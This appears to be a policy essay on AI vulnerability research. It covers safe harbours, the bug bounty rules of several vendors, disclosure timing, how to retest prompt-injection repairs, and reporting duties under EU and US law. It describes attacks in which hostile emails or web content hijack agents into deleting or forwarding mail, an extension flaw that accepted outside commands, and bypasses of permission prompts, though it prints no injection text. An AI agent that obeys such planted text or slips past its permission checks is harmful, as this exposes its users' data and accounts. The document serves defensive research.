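Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offer an appeals process and reinstate anyone suspended by mistake. Researchers need both because a company that does not sue can still stop their work by closing their accounts.

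One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, so anyone who stole data or ignored the rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to examine the facts. It works less well for account suspensions, because a vendor has to react quickly when an account keeps feeding hostile text to an agent.

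For that problem, they suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals. Vouching might not help the small security firms that have found many of the flaws in consumer agents, and appeals help only after a researcher has lost access.

Vendors have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. An older copy of OpenAI's bounty rules offers legal protection for research on "model issues", but no payment except in rare academic cases.

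In its public bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues had objected to such wording two years earlier, because it lets a company judge the good faith of a researcher whose finding embarrasses it. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers keep to its guidelines. But the safe harbour covers only legal action, and Anthropic does not promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

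Anthropic requires bounty hunters to label their requests and to create accounts with a special email address from HackerOne, the platform that runs the programme. This should make it easy for the company to avoid suspending them by mistake, but it also lets the company see which accounts belong to testers. Repeating a test on an ordinary, unlabelled account seems to break the rules that the safe harbour depends on.

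### What the bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its first one, which opened in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company as saying that these issues were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

OpenAI (2026) partly reversed that position on 25 March, when it launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty. The program accepts reports of prompt injections in which an attacker's text makes a victim's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are still excluded. Researchers can also report other potentially harmful agent actions if the harm is plausible and material, which seems to include cases where an agent overreaches without an attacker.

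The 50% threshold makes reports easier for OpenAI's staff to confirm, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. The fake restructuring email, which worked half the time, would only just qualify. An attack that works 10% of the time would not, even though an attacker can send it to thousands of people.

In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't state how many runs it uses to check the threshold. If it used ten runs and required five successes, it would reject 38% of attacks with a true success rate of exactly 50% and accept 15% of those with a true rate of 30%. A researcher with a borderline attack should therefore submit many more than ten runs.

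The reward for such a report is modest. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety programme paid at most $7,500 at launch, for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations for fixing them.

OpenAI pays much more for conventional security flaws, especially since it increased its older security bounty in November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. In OpenAI's example, the reward for a flaw that allows one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account rises from $6,500 to $51,577 with bonuses (Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille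 dans ChatGPT*).

The advertised maximum of about $172,000 is harder to reach. The base reward for an exceptional flaw is still $100,000, as it was before. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, and the published total implies another 1.15 for the top loyalty tier:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

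Someone new to the programme, with no loyalty bonus, would get $149,500 for the same discovery.

A hostile email that makes an agent forward someone's private mail could do as much damage as a stolen account, but reporting it would probably earn far less. OpenAI can move reports between the two programmes, so an attack that combines hijacking with a conventional flaw, like the one CAISI found in ChatGPT agent, might qualify for the higher rates.

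Anthropic's public bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and doesn't mention prompt injection. A second programme, described on Anthropic's support site, pays for universal jailbreaks that get past the company's classifiers. ClaudeBleed fits the first programme because it is a flaw in the extension's code. The "mailbox hygiene" email doesn't clearly fit either programme, though Anthropic's planned bounty for attacks on Opus 5 may cover such cases.

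Google is more explicit about hijacking. Its examples of qualifying attacks include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends the attacker a summary of the victim's email, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. SecurityWeek lists $20,000 as the highest reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, so the $30,000 in OODA Loop's headline presumably includes bonuses.

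Microsoft normally doesn't pay for reports of a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. This rule sensibly separates hijacking from people tricking their own chatbot. eWeek reported in 2025 that Microsoft's rewards for flaws in its Copilot assistant went up to $30,000, and up to $5,000 for moderate flaws.

| Programme | Is prompt injection covered? | What the researcher must show | Highest reward |
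|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Yes, if a third party hijacks a victim's agent | Harm or a leak, at least 50% of the time | $7,500 at launch |
| OpenAI, security | Not by itself, though OpenAI may transfer a report | A security flaw, with a bonus for a reliable demonstration | $100,000, or $171,925 with bonuses |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Not mentioned | A working, reproducible demonstration | No general maximum in the policy |
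| Google, AI products | Yes | Harm to a victim, such as changed or stolen data | $20,000 before any bonuses |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes, if it affects somebody else | A security impact on another user | $30,000 in 2025 |

OpenAI and Anthropic also treat new features in opposite ways. OpenAI pays 30% more for flaws in recent features and plans short campaigns with extra pay for testing new launches. Anthropic treats research previews and betas as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means lower rewards. It may expect new products to have many bugs that its staff already know about. But lower rewards would give a researcher who finds a serious flaw in the first week a reason to delay reporting it until the fifth. The only deterrent would be the risk that someone else reports it first. OpenAI's approach makes more sense for a preview, because an early fix protects everyone who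 joins later.

Changing the scope of a bug bounty programme seems to change what researchers report. Microsoft widened its programme to cover some open-source and third-party components, and received more than 300 additional reports, for which it paid over $800,000 (ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*). Researchers might have reported some of those flaws without payment, but probably not all.

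Paying for more reports also brings in more bad ones. According to Clubic, the widely used open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, some written by AI. Anthropic may reject AI-written reports that describe only a theoretical problem, and it requires researchers to validate every flaw themselves. These rules are easy to justify, but validating a prompt injection takes repeated runs, which somebody has to pay for.

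### Reporting and the wait

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor privately, gives it time to act and then publishes. Longpre and colleagues describe an agreed period of confidentiality, usually 90 days. The wait varies in practice. Chaikin and Sahib published Comet's screenshot flaw after 20 days and Fellou's after 62.

Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have its written confirmation. It says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, and it promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. But the policy doesn't set a date after which researchers may publish without confirmation. A researcher who does so risks losing the safe harbour, which depends on following the policy.

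A fixed disclosure deadline would suit agents better than waiting for a confirmed repair, because a vendor may never be able to confirm that a prompt injection is gone. The researcher could, for example, publish the kind of attack and its result after 90 days but withhold the text of the injection. This would help some attackers, but customers would also learn what to switch off. A longer delay is justified when a vendor can show that it is close to a repair and that customers have no useful way to protect themselves until then.

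Microsoft asks researchers to include the product's version number in a report, or a web address if the flaw is in an online service. A cloud agent may have no version number, and its address stays the same when the vendor retrains the model. If the vendor retrains it before anyone checks the report, the attack may stop working and an accurate report may look false.

Researchers may also not know which company to send a report to. Microsoft tells them to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, but a researcher who hijacks Copilot from outside can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the software Microsoft built around it. It is safest to send the report to both companies, if their confidentiality rules allow it. Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws in other companies' products, which is useful because an attack on one product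 often works on others.

### Why repairs are hard to finish

An ordinary software flaw can have a quick, specific fix. On 26 December 2025, the security firm Koi reported that code on a subdomain of claude.ai could send commands to Anthropic's Chrome extension as if the user had typed them. The extension trusted every address that matched a broad pattern. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that Anthropic replaced the pattern with a strict check and that the fix arrived on 15 January. Anyone could then test whether the extension still accepted commands from that subdomain.

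Even this repair left a related weakness, the ClaudeBleed flaw, which LayerX reported in April. Anthropic had restricted which sites could send commands, but not who could send them from the permitted site.

An agent's vulnerability to hostile emails usually can't be fixed by correcting a single line of code. Anthropic trains Claude on injections hidden in simulated web pages, rewards it for refusing to follow them, and uses classifiers to scan untrusted content before Claude acts on it. The training and the classifiers make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a feature and need protections that limit the harm.

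A vendor should therefore test the repair against attacks that differ from the reported one in a known way. Suppose an email posing as the IT department gets an agent to delete mail in 12 of 20 runs. After the repair it fails in all 20. The vendor could then change one thing at a time, with another 20 runs for each change:

- The message comes from the payroll department.
- The same message arrives in a calendar invitation.
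- The user asks the agent to handle the inbox instead of summarising it.
- The attacker wants the mail forwarded, not deleted.

If the calendar invitation works in 7 runs and the other three variants never do, the vendor has probably protected email but not calendar invitations. If all four fail, the repair is broader than a block on one wording, though a fifth variant may still work. As in any retest, the vendor should withhold the variants from the engineers and include some harmless messages, in this case genuine IT notices.

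The person who found the attack is often in a good position to design these variants, but the bounty rules give them little reason to. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and only to the first person who reported it. Microsoft typically won't pay for reports of a type of flaw while it investigates a broad mitigation. If a vendor defines the underlying cause as language models sometimes following instructions in text from strangers, it could treat almost every prompt injection as a duplicate.

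Vendors have a reason for such rules, since someone could otherwise use a program to reword one attack a thousand times and claim a bounty for each version. The extra reward that He and colleagues gave their attack program suggests a compromise: the vendor could pay well for a new strategy and very little for a new wording of an old one. Paying the original finder a small fee to attack the repaired version would also help.

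A closed report doesn't always mean the flaw has been fixed. In its May policy, Anthropic said it was working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission requests, and that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. Until the fix arrives, the bypasses in those closed reports still work, though one general fix may well be better than many small ones.

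### What the law requires of vendors

Bounties and safe harbours are voluntary, but in the European Union some reporting became compulsory on 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

The act applies to products with digital elements, both hardware and software, and to any remote data processing by the manufacturer that the product needs to work. A browser, extension or phone app with an agent in it appears to qualify, as do the vendor's servers behind it. An agent that people use only through a website is harder to classify, because the act doesn't generally cover standalone online services. The reporting duty applies to the product, so a company that builds an agent on another company's model can't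 leave it to the model's developer.

A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline, since the manufacturer has to report only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A manufacturer could know for months that its agent obeys a certain kind of email without having to report it under this rule. One with weak monitoring might also have less to report than a careful one, because it would detect fewer attacks.

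In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which can include misleading claims about a product's security. The law applies to a consumer AI feature regardless of who developed the underlying model. Promises specific enough for an outsider to test would be easier to challenge than vague ones. But the law doesn't generally require a vendor to publish an attack success rate, so a company can comply while telling its customers very little.
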